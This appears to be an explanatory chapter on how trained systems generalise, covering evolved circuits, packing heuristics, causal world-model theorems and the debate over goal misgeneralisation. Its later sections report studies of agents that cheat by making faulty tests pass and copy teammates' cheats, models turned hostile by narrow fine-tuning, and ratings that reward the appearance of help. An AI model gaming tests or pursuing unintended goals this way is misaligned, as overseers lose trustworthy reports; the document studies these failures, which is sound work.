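Internal evidence can show conclusively that a model relies on a shortcut. If removing the neurons that respond to the colour of a digit destroys a classifier's accuracy, the classifier was relying on colour, however well it scored. Showing that a good mechanism will work on every input is much harder. Nikankin and colleagues, and Naganna and colleagues, looked for circuits using only problems that the models had solved. Such a circuit explains those successes, but on another input the model may use other parts, or the same parts may fail.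 Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons were enough for 80 per cent of the problems they tried, but the other 20 per cent needed something more.

Testers can use even a partial explanation to decide where to look. With the pizza formula, for example, they can look at nearly opposite pairs. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues could go further and compare their explanation with the network's answer to every possible question, because there were only 12,769.

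## Change the training so that general solutions win

Developers who find that a system relies on a shortcut can change its training so that the shortcut no longer works. Selection and gradient descent act only on current performance, but if conditions keep changing during the search, both can favor solutions that cope with change, and these may also cope with later changes of the same kind.

Suppose a population's task changes every 20 generations. A design that needs 12 generations of mutation to recover works for only 8 of every 20 generations, while one that recovers in a single generation works for 19. The quicker design leaves more descendants, even though selection acts only on how well individuals do at the current task.

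### Circuits that evolved under changing goals

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested this idea on simulated logic circuits. A string of bits, the circuit's genome, set how its components were wired together. Each circuit took four yes-or-no inputs, and its fitness was the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gave the right output. One population evolved towards a single goal throughout:

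G1 = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. For another population, the goal switched every 20 generations among G1 and two relatives, in which EQ is true when the two inputs are the same:

G2 = (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z)

G3 = (x XOR y) OR (w EQ z)

A switch from G1 to G2 reverses the right output for 8 of the 16 input combinations, so a circuit that was perfect for G1 gets half of them wrong. After a few thousand generations, the population with changing goals often recovered from a switch within one generation, usually through one or two mutations. The fixed-goal population needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations to recover from its first switch.

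The circuits that evolved under changing goals had one part that compared x with y, another that compared w with z, and a third that combined the results. A mutation at certain positions turned an XOR part into an EQ part without changing the rest. The circuits that evolved under a fixed goal had no separate parts like these, even though their goal could be divided in the same way.

Quick recovery on old goals might only show that the genomes had stored those goals. Parter and colleagues therefore mixed equal numbers from both populations, set a goal that neither had faced, and recorded whose descendants took over. They did the same with RNA strands selected for folding into shapes made of loops.

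| New goal | Circuits: runs won by the changing-goal population | RNA: runs won by the changing-goal population |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar parts in a new combination | About 75% | About 68% |
| One unfamiliar part | About 70% | No significant advantage in speed |
| Chosen at random | About 50% | – |

This is not quite robustness, because a circuit still fails at a new goal until the right mutation occurs. The fixed-goal populations were more robust to mutation, since more of their mutations had no effect. In machine learning, the closest counterpart to the changing-goal population is a network that still needs retraining but can learn a new task from a few examples.

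### When evolution settles for a quick fix

Changing the conditions is not always enough to produce general solutions. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated a network of genes that regulate one another and turn an embryo into an adult. They pictured the adult as an insect with four features, such as antennae and a tail, each with two possible states. Eight combinations of these states were possible targets. The network evolved towards three of them in turn, and they then recorded which adults it produced from random embryos. They varied how often the target changed while keeping the total at 24 million generations.

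| Generations between changes | What the network produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise insect that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | The three past targets and, less often, three new members of the family |
| 2,000,000 | The first two targets |
| 4,000,000 | The first target only |

No rate of change produced the whole family. When conditions changed slowly, selection perfected a solution to an early target and made other forms hard to reach. When they changed very fast, it favoured whatever did best on average. Even at a moderate rate, the network eventually overfitted. Its match to the whole family improved at first, then got worse while its match to the three past targets kept improving.

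Machine-learning researchers use the term regularisation for methods that discourage overfitting, and Kouvaris and colleagues tried biological versions of two of them. One was random noise in the target at every generation. The other was a cost on the connections between genes, which is plausible because a cell spends energy making the proteins that regulate its genes. Fitness then became

fitness = match to the current target − λ × cost of connections

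where λ sets how much the cost matters. The cost was either the average size of the connections or the average of their squared sizes.

Noise delayed the overfitting but did not prevent it. The squared cost stopped the match to the whole family from getting worse, but the network still could not produce at least one insect in the family. With the plain cost, the network produced all eight insects after evolving on only three.

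Removing a connection of strength 0.1 lowers the plain cost by 0.1 but the squared cost by only 0.01, so many weak connections remain under the squared cost. In this model, weak connections between features reflected coincidences in the three past targets, such as two features that happened to appear together. Under the plain cost, removing these connections raised fitness immediately, so selection could favor their removal before any new target appeared.

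A regularisation strength of λ = 0.22 gave the perfect result, while 0.4 kept the network from learning anything useful. The test suited the plain penalty because the features in the family varied independently. If two features had to match in future conditions, the same penalty might remove a connection the organism needed.

### The same remedies in machine learning

Weight decay is a penalty that works like the squared cost. Nanda and colleagues' network needed it to learn addition on a clock. When the shortcut is the simpler rule, as it was for the coloured digits, the training data must also include enough examples where the shortcut fails.

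Robot engineers can produce such examples by simulation. They train a controller while randomly varying simulated properties they cannot measure exactly, such as friction and weight, so that the real world resembles one more variation. Researchers at OpenAI tested this in 2018 on a robotic hand that had to turn a block to one requested position after another. The real hand managed a median of 13 turns before failing when its controller was trained with varied simulations, compared with zero when it was trained with a single unvaried simulation. The varied training needed about 100 years of simulated practice instead of three.

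In both kinds of training, a developer has to decide what to vary. They can include the changes they expect, but unexpected changes do the most harm. A program can instead search for the variations that the current solution handles worst.

### Packing rules that failed outside their training data

Suppose a warehouse must put each arriving item into a container straight away and cannot move it later. The classical best-fit rule chooses the fullest container that still has room. To judge a rule, researchers compare the number of containers it uses with a lower bound L, the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a container and rounded up:

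waste = (containers used − L) / L

A method called Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) uses a language model instead of random mutation to write short programs. Each program scores every open container for each arriving item, and the item goes into the container with the highest score. A computer tests the programs and keeps the best, which the model modifies or uses as a starting point for new ones.

Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, ran this search with 1,000 programs and a population of ten. The training set was five sequences of 5,000 items, all with sizes drawn from the Weibull family of bell-like distributions. They then tested the winning rule on items whose sizes were spread evenly between 1 and the container's capacity of 200. These items needed at least about 2,500 containers. The evolved rule used about 130 more than that minimum (5.2 per cent), and best-fit used about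 43 more (1.7 per cent).

Their own method, RAISE, adds a search for hard cases:

1. The language model evolves packing rules as before for five generations.
2. A separate program takes the best rule so far and makes up eight distributions of item sizes. It builds each one from nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items or two separate clusters.
3. If a distribution differs from the nearest training sequence by more than a limit ε, the program moves it back to that limit.
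4. The program draws items from each distribution, runs the rule on them, and keeps the four distributions that cause the most waste. It recombines and mutates these, and repeats the process for four generations.
5. It adds the worst sequence it found to the training set. All the packing rules get new scores on the enlarged set, and the cycle starts again.

The limit in step 3 keeps the search from optimizing for deliveries that would never occur. The table shows the percentage of waste for containers of capacity 200 and sequences of 5,000 items. ReEvo is another language-model search that does not use hard cases.

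| Rule | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fit | 1.72 | 2.80 | 1.91 | 0.30 | 3.01 | 1.95 |
| EoH | 5.18 | 6.31 | 1.32 | 5.30 | 5.77 | 4.78 |
| ReEvo | 5.47 | 6.54 | 0.71 | 3.01 | 3.22 | 3.79 |
| EoH-S | 2.32 | 3.01 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 2.04 | 1.83 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.001 | 3.81 | 4.23 | 0.82 | 3.44 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.95 | 2.91 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.92 | 1.67 |
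| RAISE, ε = 0.010 | 1.67 | 2.76 | 2.06 | 0.35 | 2.80 | 1.93 |

With ε at 0.002, RAISE removed most of the damage. Over all 60 test sets, which also varied the capacity and the number of items, it averaged 1.95 per cent waste, slightly less than best-fit's average of about 2.1 per cent. When Liu and colleagues switched off the search for hard cases, the average was 3.60 per cent.

The choice of ε made a large difference. At 0.001, RAISE did worse than best-fit, and a designer without the test distributions would have had no obvious way to know that 0.002 was better. The evidence is mixed on whether the limit itself matters. Waste rose to 5.96 per cent when the researchers skipped the step that moves distributions back to the limit, but only to 2.01 per cent in another version that did not enforce the limit.

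EoH-S is weak evidence that varied training data also works. Its average waste was less than half of EoH's, and according to the main account of the experiment, it trained on 128 varied sequences instead of five. But an appendix lists it among the methods trained on the same five sequences. EoH-S also searches differently, for a set of rules that complement one another, so the data alone may not explain the improvement.

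The rule RAISE produced is partly a rediscovery of best-fit. It scores fuller containers higher and adds a large bonus for an exact fit. It also measures leftover space as a fraction of the room available, so its scores depend less on container size. Liu and colleagues think this helps it generalise, but they did not test each feature separately.

Evolved rules were much less fragile on two other problems. In factory scheduling with ten machines, EoH's schedules took 1.228 times the theoretical minimum time and RAISE's took 1.227 times, while the best classical rule's took 1.356 times. The search for hard cases may have added so little there because the job lengths in the training data were uniformly distributed and already covered the full range.

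### Must a robust system learn causes?

The packing rules cope with changes in one property, the distribution of item sizes. A system that coped with every kind of change would need to know much more about its surroundings. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They showed that if an agent's average payoff stays close to the best possible across a wide enough set of changes to its environment, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, meaning a description of which things influence which, and how strongly.

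The proof shows how to reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions. For example, suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat everyone on a ward for an illness. Compared with doing nothing, treatment is worth 3 units for a patient who has the illness and −1 for a healthy one. A chemical spill has exposed one group of people, of whom an unknown share p are ill. If a share q of the patients on the ward come from this group and the rest are certainly healthy, the average gain from treating a patient is

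q × (3p − (1 − p)) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1.

An ideal doctor therefore starts treating when q passes 1/(4p). If the doctor starts at q = 0.5 for a group exposed to the chemical, p is 0.5 in that group. If the doctor starts only at q = 0.625 for a group protected from it, p is 0.4, so exposure raises the rate of illness from 40 to 50 per cent. This causal effect can be inferred from the doctor's decisions, even though nobody asked the doctor about causes.

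A doctor whose decisions are slightly worse than ideal reveals slightly less. If regret can reach 0.1, the decisions place the illness rate between 45 and 56 per cent with exposure and between 36 and 44 per cent without it, which is enough to show that exposure raises the rate. If regret can reach 0.2, the ranges widen to 42 to 63 and 33 to 50 per cent and overlap, so the decisions may not show whether exposure matters. In general, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to regret while regret is small, and weak causal links are the first to disappear from the model.

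The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not change the conditions that determine its payoff. This fits diagnosis and classification but not driving a car.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so no single answer is right everywhere.
- The shifts include resetting any relevant variable, even one the agent cannot observe, as well as random mixtures of such changes.
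- The agent knows which shift has happened. This makes its task easier, so an agent that must work out the shift for itself needs at least as much knowledge.

Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable can change without affecting the average payoff.

### From shifts to goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the argument to agents that act repeatedly and pursue many goals in one environment. A goal may consist of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order, and the agent must reach each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true chance that an action leads from one given state to another, an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

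√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot will push a sticking door 100 times and must commit in advance to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent robot picks the likelier outcome. If it changes its choice when k is about 30, the door must open on about 30 per cent of pushes.

| Steps in the longest goals (n) | Permitted failure rate (δ) | True chance (P) | Largest error |
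|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

An agent that handles longer goals must have a more accurate model. But the permitted error for a rare event can be larger than the event's probability, as in the last row, so an agent can meet the standard with almost no information about such events. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals cover only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities.

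This version assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent observes all of it, that its rules stay the same, and that every state can eventually be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they observe only in part. Both versions assume that someone tells the agent its goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops this assumption and considers agents that observe only their own experience, so they must hold any information about the world in memory.

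### What follows for real systems

No real system has low regret under every possible change. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have learned a less complete causal model. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law does not contradict the theorems, because it was that accurate on only one task and one family of solar systems.

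The model can sometimes be recovered even when an assumption is not met. In a small experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing. The researchers still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

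The theorems are most useful for showing what training cannot guarantee. If a causal model cannot be worked out from the training data and the developer's other assumptions, no training method can guarantee low regret across all these shifts. The theorems do not show that ordinary training will produce an agent with low regret, or how such an agent would use what it has learned. A very large table listing the right choice for every shift would satisfy the first theorem, because an observer could reconstruct the causal model from it.

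Suppose hospital records show that infected patients usually have a fever. These records fit two explanations: infection causes fever, or fever causes infection. Now suppose the hospital gives everyone a drug that lowers temperature. If infection causes fever, a normal temperature no longer counts against infection, but if fever causes infection, the drug prevents infections. A classifier trained only on the old records has no basis for choosing between these explanations. More records of the same kind would not help, but some from patients who had taken the drug could settle the question.

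### Shared structure and its price

Varied training prepares a system for changes like the ones it trained on. Parter's circuits had no advantage on random goals because those goals did not divide into the familiar parts. When the researchers switched between two random goals during evolution, the population usually found no design that could adapt quickly to both. In a few cases it learned to switch between the two but remained poor at new goals. Similarly, training on hand-built positions protected KataGo mainly against attacks that resembled those positions.

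The benefit can also fade. When Parter and colleagues took circuits that had evolved under changing goals and then held the goal fixed, with a slight penalty on extra components, the circuits lost much of their adaptability within a few tens of generations. A similar preference for simplicity had helped the simulated insects generalise, but their targets kept changing. Under a fixed goal, extra components that prepare a circuit for other goals are penalised and bring no benefit. A model trained on varied data may lose adaptability in the same way if its developer then tunes it for a long time on one narrow task.

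Adaptable circuits usually needed more components than the best circuit for a single goal. Training packing rules on hard cases had a similar drawback on lognormal item sizes, where rules tuned without hard cases already did well. ReEvo wasted 0.71 per cent there, compared with 1.25 per cent for RAISE at its best setting. With RAISE's widest search for hard cases, waste rose to 2.06 per cent, worse than best-fit.

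Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often conditions change. For a warehouse that received only lognormal and uniform deliveries, RAISE would waste less than ReEvo on average if more than about 13 per cent of the deliveries were uniform.

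## Ask whether trained goals carry over as well as trained skills

A packing rule that wastes containers on unfamiliar deliveries is doing the right job badly. A trained agent can also fail by keeping its skill in new conditions but using it for something its developers did not want, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. An agent has a "goal" in this sense if an observer can predict its actions better by assuming that it is heading for some outcome than by treating it as a set of fixed reactions, whether or not it has wishes or feelings.

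When an agent loses its skill, the failure is usually obvious and any harm it does is accidental. If it keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal, it can appear to work properly for a long time, and the more skilled it is, the more harm it can do.

### The coin at the end of the level

The first experiments to show this used small networks and simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other rewards. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

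The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still ran, jumped and dodged well, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward. Going right seems to have been easier to learn, and once it worked, training had little left to correct, much as in gradient starvation.

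A success rate alone can hide this failure. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a program that moved right and jumped or ducked at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from having partly learned the goal.

The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's second network, which estimated how much reward was still to come, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was in view. So the two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

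The agents in their other games made similar mistakes:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the top right corner |
| A yellow line to reach | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

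More varied training helped, but some games needed more variety than others. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere. In the maze, however, the agent kept relying on location unless the cheese was spread over quite a large area in training.

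Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to calculate which kind of failure has occurred. Take the path that an agent followed through a grid of squares. Let p_goal be the probability of that path if the agent is heading for some square, averaged over all the squares it might be heading for, and p_fixed its probability if the agent only reacts by fixed rules to whatever is in front of it. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

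chance that the agent is pursuing a goal = p_goal / (p_goal + p_fixed).

Paths that led to the target's old location scored 0.9999. The paths of an agent that had memorised one route, and wandered when it started elsewhere, scored 0.07. This calculation quickly becomes impossible as systems get larger, so testers have to do something closer to moving the coin.

### The argument from human evolution

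Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect much more capable AI systems to fail in the same way, with catastrophic results. Their main example is the human species. It relies on inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how successfully an organism passes on its genes, counting the copies that relatives pass on thanks to its help. The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors according to one measure, fitness.
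2. The people it produced do not aim at fitness. They use contraception, and men do not spend their savings on chances to donate sperm.
3. A search can therefore score candidates on one measure and still produce a capable agent that aims at something else.
4. Training a neural network is a search of the same general kind.
5. Training an AI system to be helpful may therefore produce a capable system that aims at something else, and the difference may show only when the system has new options.

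Before people invented condoms and ice cream, hunger and sexual desire helped them have children who survived. The drives then stayed the same while their results changed. This resembles an evolutionary trap, except that people created the new environment themselves.

Yudkowsky, quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), adds a reason to expect skills to survive such a change better than goals. He argues that a wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, so training or experience can correct it. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the reward in every training case but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. This matters in what Soares calls the sharp left turn, when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not.

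Soares thinks it should be uncontroversial that people trade fitness against other things, such as art and good food. He also believes that the future would go badly if an AI system valued what is good only in the way that people value fitness, but he regards this claim as more debatable.

### Was fitness ever the goal?

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, replies that fitness measures selection and was never its target. If a breeder lets only pale moths reproduce, genes for paleness have high fitness, but the breeder is selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strong that selection is. The traits that natural selection favors also keep changing. Dark moths did better in English cities blackened by soot, and pale ones did better again when the air cleared.

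Sotala argues that people still have the desires that selection favoured. They enjoy sex, many want children, and most care for the children they have. They also weigh children against other things, as people did long before modern contraception, when they limited their families by means that included infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers. A modern couple with one child may be making the same evolved trade-off in richer surroundings. If so, evolution gives some weak evidence that trained goals last. Such goals might last even better in an AI system whose developers keep rewarding the same thing.

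This is a good objection to the first step of the argument, but it is less reassuring for developers than it seems. By the same reasoning, the CoinRun agent did not fail either, because training had reinforced running to the right and the agent kept doing so. Its developers had rewarded the same thing throughout and still did not get an agent that collects coins.

### Are humans a success?

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts that evolution has something like a goal and argues that humans have met it spectacularly. He estimates that our species has done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape. If intelligence regularly led species to stop having children, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that did so, and we know of none. Cannell also thinks that critics pay too much attention to the mechanism. Evolution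 gave people several overlapping drives that lead them to leave many descendants, whether or not they think about fitness.

Byrnes concedes that our survival is weaker evidence because only a species that survived could ask the question. He adds that women in most countries now have, on average, well below the 2.1 children needed to keep the population stable.

The main counter-argument in the comments on Cannell's post is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share p of a population carries a gene, that animals without it leave 1.10 − 0.20p surviving offspring each, and that carriers always leave 5 per cent more than that, so the gene spreads. While it is rare, the population grows by about 10 per cent per generation. Once every animal has it, each leaves only 0.945 offspring,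 and the population shrinks. Selection within a species therefore does not optimise for population size, and choosing that as the goal afterwards guarantees the conclusion that evolution succeeded.

Cannell answers that groups and species compete too, which limits such genes, and that humans have done well by any reasonable measure. His critics reply that selection between species is far weaker than selection within them, and that by their measure, people who could have more children but choose not to are failing.

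### Does training resemble evolution?

Others accept that evolution produced people who don't aim at fitness but deny that this is much evidence about AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the sudden human advance had a cause that AI training lacks. In other animals, almost everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes accumulate. Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion times per generation, while evolution makes one adjustment. When humans began to pass knowledge on through culture, even one part in 10,000 of this learning was enough to make progress about 100,000 times as fast. AI developers don't train a network for billions of steps and then discard the result, so they can't get a similar speedup by keeping learning that used to be lost.

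Pope also rejects the comparison of ancestral and modern life to a model's training and later use. He regards ancient and modern people as separate training runs, because they have similar genes but grew up in different surroundings. A person born today did not first learn to live on the savannah and then move to a city. His argument fits differences between generations better than changes within one life. Many women who took the contraceptive pill in the 1960s had grown up without it, although Pope could reply that they were still learning.

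*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argues that gradient descent shapes behaviour more precisely than natural selection does. Selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. The founders consider a child's upbringing a better comparison for training than evolution is. A child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

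Others propose selective breeding as the closest analogy, because breeders, like AI developers, choose both the environment and the traits they reward. Dogs of most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and those that do mostly come from breeds bred for aggression. This is encouraging about how trained goals hold up in conditions the breeders knew. But even a supporter of the analogy concedes that a dog with superhuman intelligence might build a world that suits dogs better than people.

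Some of these disagreements concern facts, and others concern what to count as the goal:

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| People use contraception and do not try to maximise their descendants | Fact, which both sides accept |
| Fitness was evolution's goal | A choice of description, because evolution intends nothing |
| Humans have failed, or succeeded, by that standard | Whether the standard is a gene's relative frequency, the size of the population or the survival of certain drives |
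| Culture caused the sudden human advance | Fact, though the evidence is indirect |
| AI training is similar enough for the lesson to carry over | Facts about both processes, and a judgement about which differences matter |

The second and third claims have no counterpart in AI. Developers intend a system to do something, so they can check whether it does, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin.

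### A designer who leaves

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of training, but he thinks a better analogy still gives reason for worry. He imagines a designer, Ev, who wants humans to have high fitness. She gives them a brain that learns and innate drives, such as liking sweet food and disliking pain. She tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, where they do well, and then leaves them alone until today. Ev corresponds to the programmers, and each person's lifetime of learning corresponds to AI training.

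Ev would recognise people's drives but not much of what they do with them. They drink cola, explore imaginary landscapes in video games, and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Nobody had changed her design, but over generations people created new options for themselves, and she could not have tested their reactions to things that did not yet exist. Byrnes claims that Ev would be surprised, and that developers might be too. He does not claim that she would be disappointed, since that depends on what she really wanted.

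The optimists' best answer is that knowing what you want is much easier than knowing how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one. So if training can give an AI system human preferences at all, those preferences could cover actions far beyond what people know how to do. Developers can also supervise their systems continuously, which Ev did not do.

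Byrnes thinks much depends on supervision, because people who check each step can correct an AI system when it discovers a new option. He worries about systems that keep learning and inventing on their own. In replies to comments, he argues that evidence from current models cannot settle the matter because they do not yet do this. One commenter answered that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that work on one should mostly work on the next.

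Byrnes wrote in January 2025, before AI systems had proved famous conjectures. Those proofs show that models can go well beyond existing knowledge, but he had already treated mathematics as a special case because a computer can check a proof. We can learn little from these proofs about how a system would develop its own judgement in politics or business.

By 2026 some critics wanted to drop the analogy. They argued that broad comparisons made sense when nobody had capable AI systems to study, but that direct evidence now outweighs them, just as knowledge of a particular war is a better guide to its casualties than the average of all wars. A defender can accept this and keep the core of the argument, which does not depend on evolution. A low loss does not show how a network achieves it, or therefore what the network will do under other conditions. The CoinRun agent is one example, and the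 equally accurate image classifiers that behaved differently on distorted pictures are another. This argument shows that goals can fail to carry over, but not how often that happens.

Barnett and colleagues think everyday use of AI models already suggests that trained goals carry over. Millions of people use the models in situations that never appeared in training, and they rarely catch one plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained the models to sound friendly, so friendliness shows little about what drives them. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies of planning to poison everyone. Good behaviour is evidence about a system's goal to the extent that a system with a different goal would have behaved differently in the same situations. The CoinRun agent could have finished 100,000 more ordinary levels without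 showing whether it was after the coin.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In experiments, language models have also learned something too broad, the opposite of what happened in CoinRun. In 2025 Betley and colleagues took a language model that its developers had trained to behave well and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples, in this case computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

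Fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic can have a large effect on its behaviour elsewhere. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice. The share of its open-ended answers that a grader judged misaligned rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

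The researchers then tried to undo the damage without retraining, by pushing the fine-tuned model's activations along a direction they had found to correspond to honesty in the original model. The more effective of two versions cut misaligned answers to 20.8 per cent, about half the earlier rate, and raised honesty to 74.6 per cent, higher than before the fine-tuning. The damaged model had evidently kept a usable internal representation of honesty, even though its answers reflected it less.

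That result fits the starting hypothesis of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that training on insecure code erodes the model's alignment training, its earlier training to behave as people want. On this view, the model loses a thin layer of good behaviour more than it acquires a new goal. But according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the cause remains contested, partly because researchers have tested rival explanations on different models and data.

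The size of the effect is also uncertain. The measured rate changes substantially when a different grader scores the same answers, or when researchers move the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Some bad answers may come from a general loss of ability, which would be a failure of skill. The type of misbehaviour also depends on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those fine-tuned on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one task should therefore retest its general behaviour afterwards, using more than one grader.

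### Cheating among teams of agents

Seeing what other models do can also change a model's behaviour without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which missed a correctly specified reward, a reward-hacking agent scores well on a measure that does not capture what people want.

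Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, 16,129 of which used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the problem. They cheated if they made the test pass, for instance with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

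Working alone, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, where a program had labelled each submission accepted or rejected.

| What gpt-5.6-luna agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
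| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

In the first round, when the record was still empty and gave teams no example to follow, 33 per cent of their agents cheated. Vaid traced this largely to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept any program that passed the tests agents could see. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents that saw this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not see it.

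Two explanations for the copying are plausible, and both have support. Agents may treat the label as permission, which would explain why they copied an accepted cheat more often than the same cheat with a different label. The record also shows agents how to cheat, which would explain why many of them copied cheats marked as rejected. Adding a working cheat with no label or author raised cheating among single agents only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, so knowing the method does not by itself explain the 94 per cent.

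Although the model's weights never changed, the habit carried over to new problems, mostly while the earlier conversation was still in the agent's context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat 70 per cent of the time on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

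In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. This is weaker evidence of copying than the controlled experiments, because some problems lead more agents to cheat, including neighbours, even without copying. On one of the two problems, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. On the other, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when those agents stayed silent. In smaller teams, warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied an accepted one.

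Good behaviour can also persist in this setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Inability to work out the cheat cannot explain this, because the model could see the cheat and correctly identified the fault. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain the contrast with other models, but did not test this.

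Honest behavior in one setting is not enough to show that a model's honesty is robust. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied reward hacks from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, but the experiments show that testing agents one at a time can miss a failure that appears when the same agents work together.

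### High scores and real help

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, share a concern that it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than teaching it to help people.

For most questions, aiming to help and aiming for high ratings produce the same answers, because people give high ratings to answers that help them. The two aims can produce different answers when an answer looks better than it is, or when the work is too difficult for the rater to judge. As with the coin and the right-hand wall, ratings cannot favour real help over the appearance of help when raters see no difference. Unlike in the coin example, though, the appearance of help may score higher than real help, so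 training could actively favour it.

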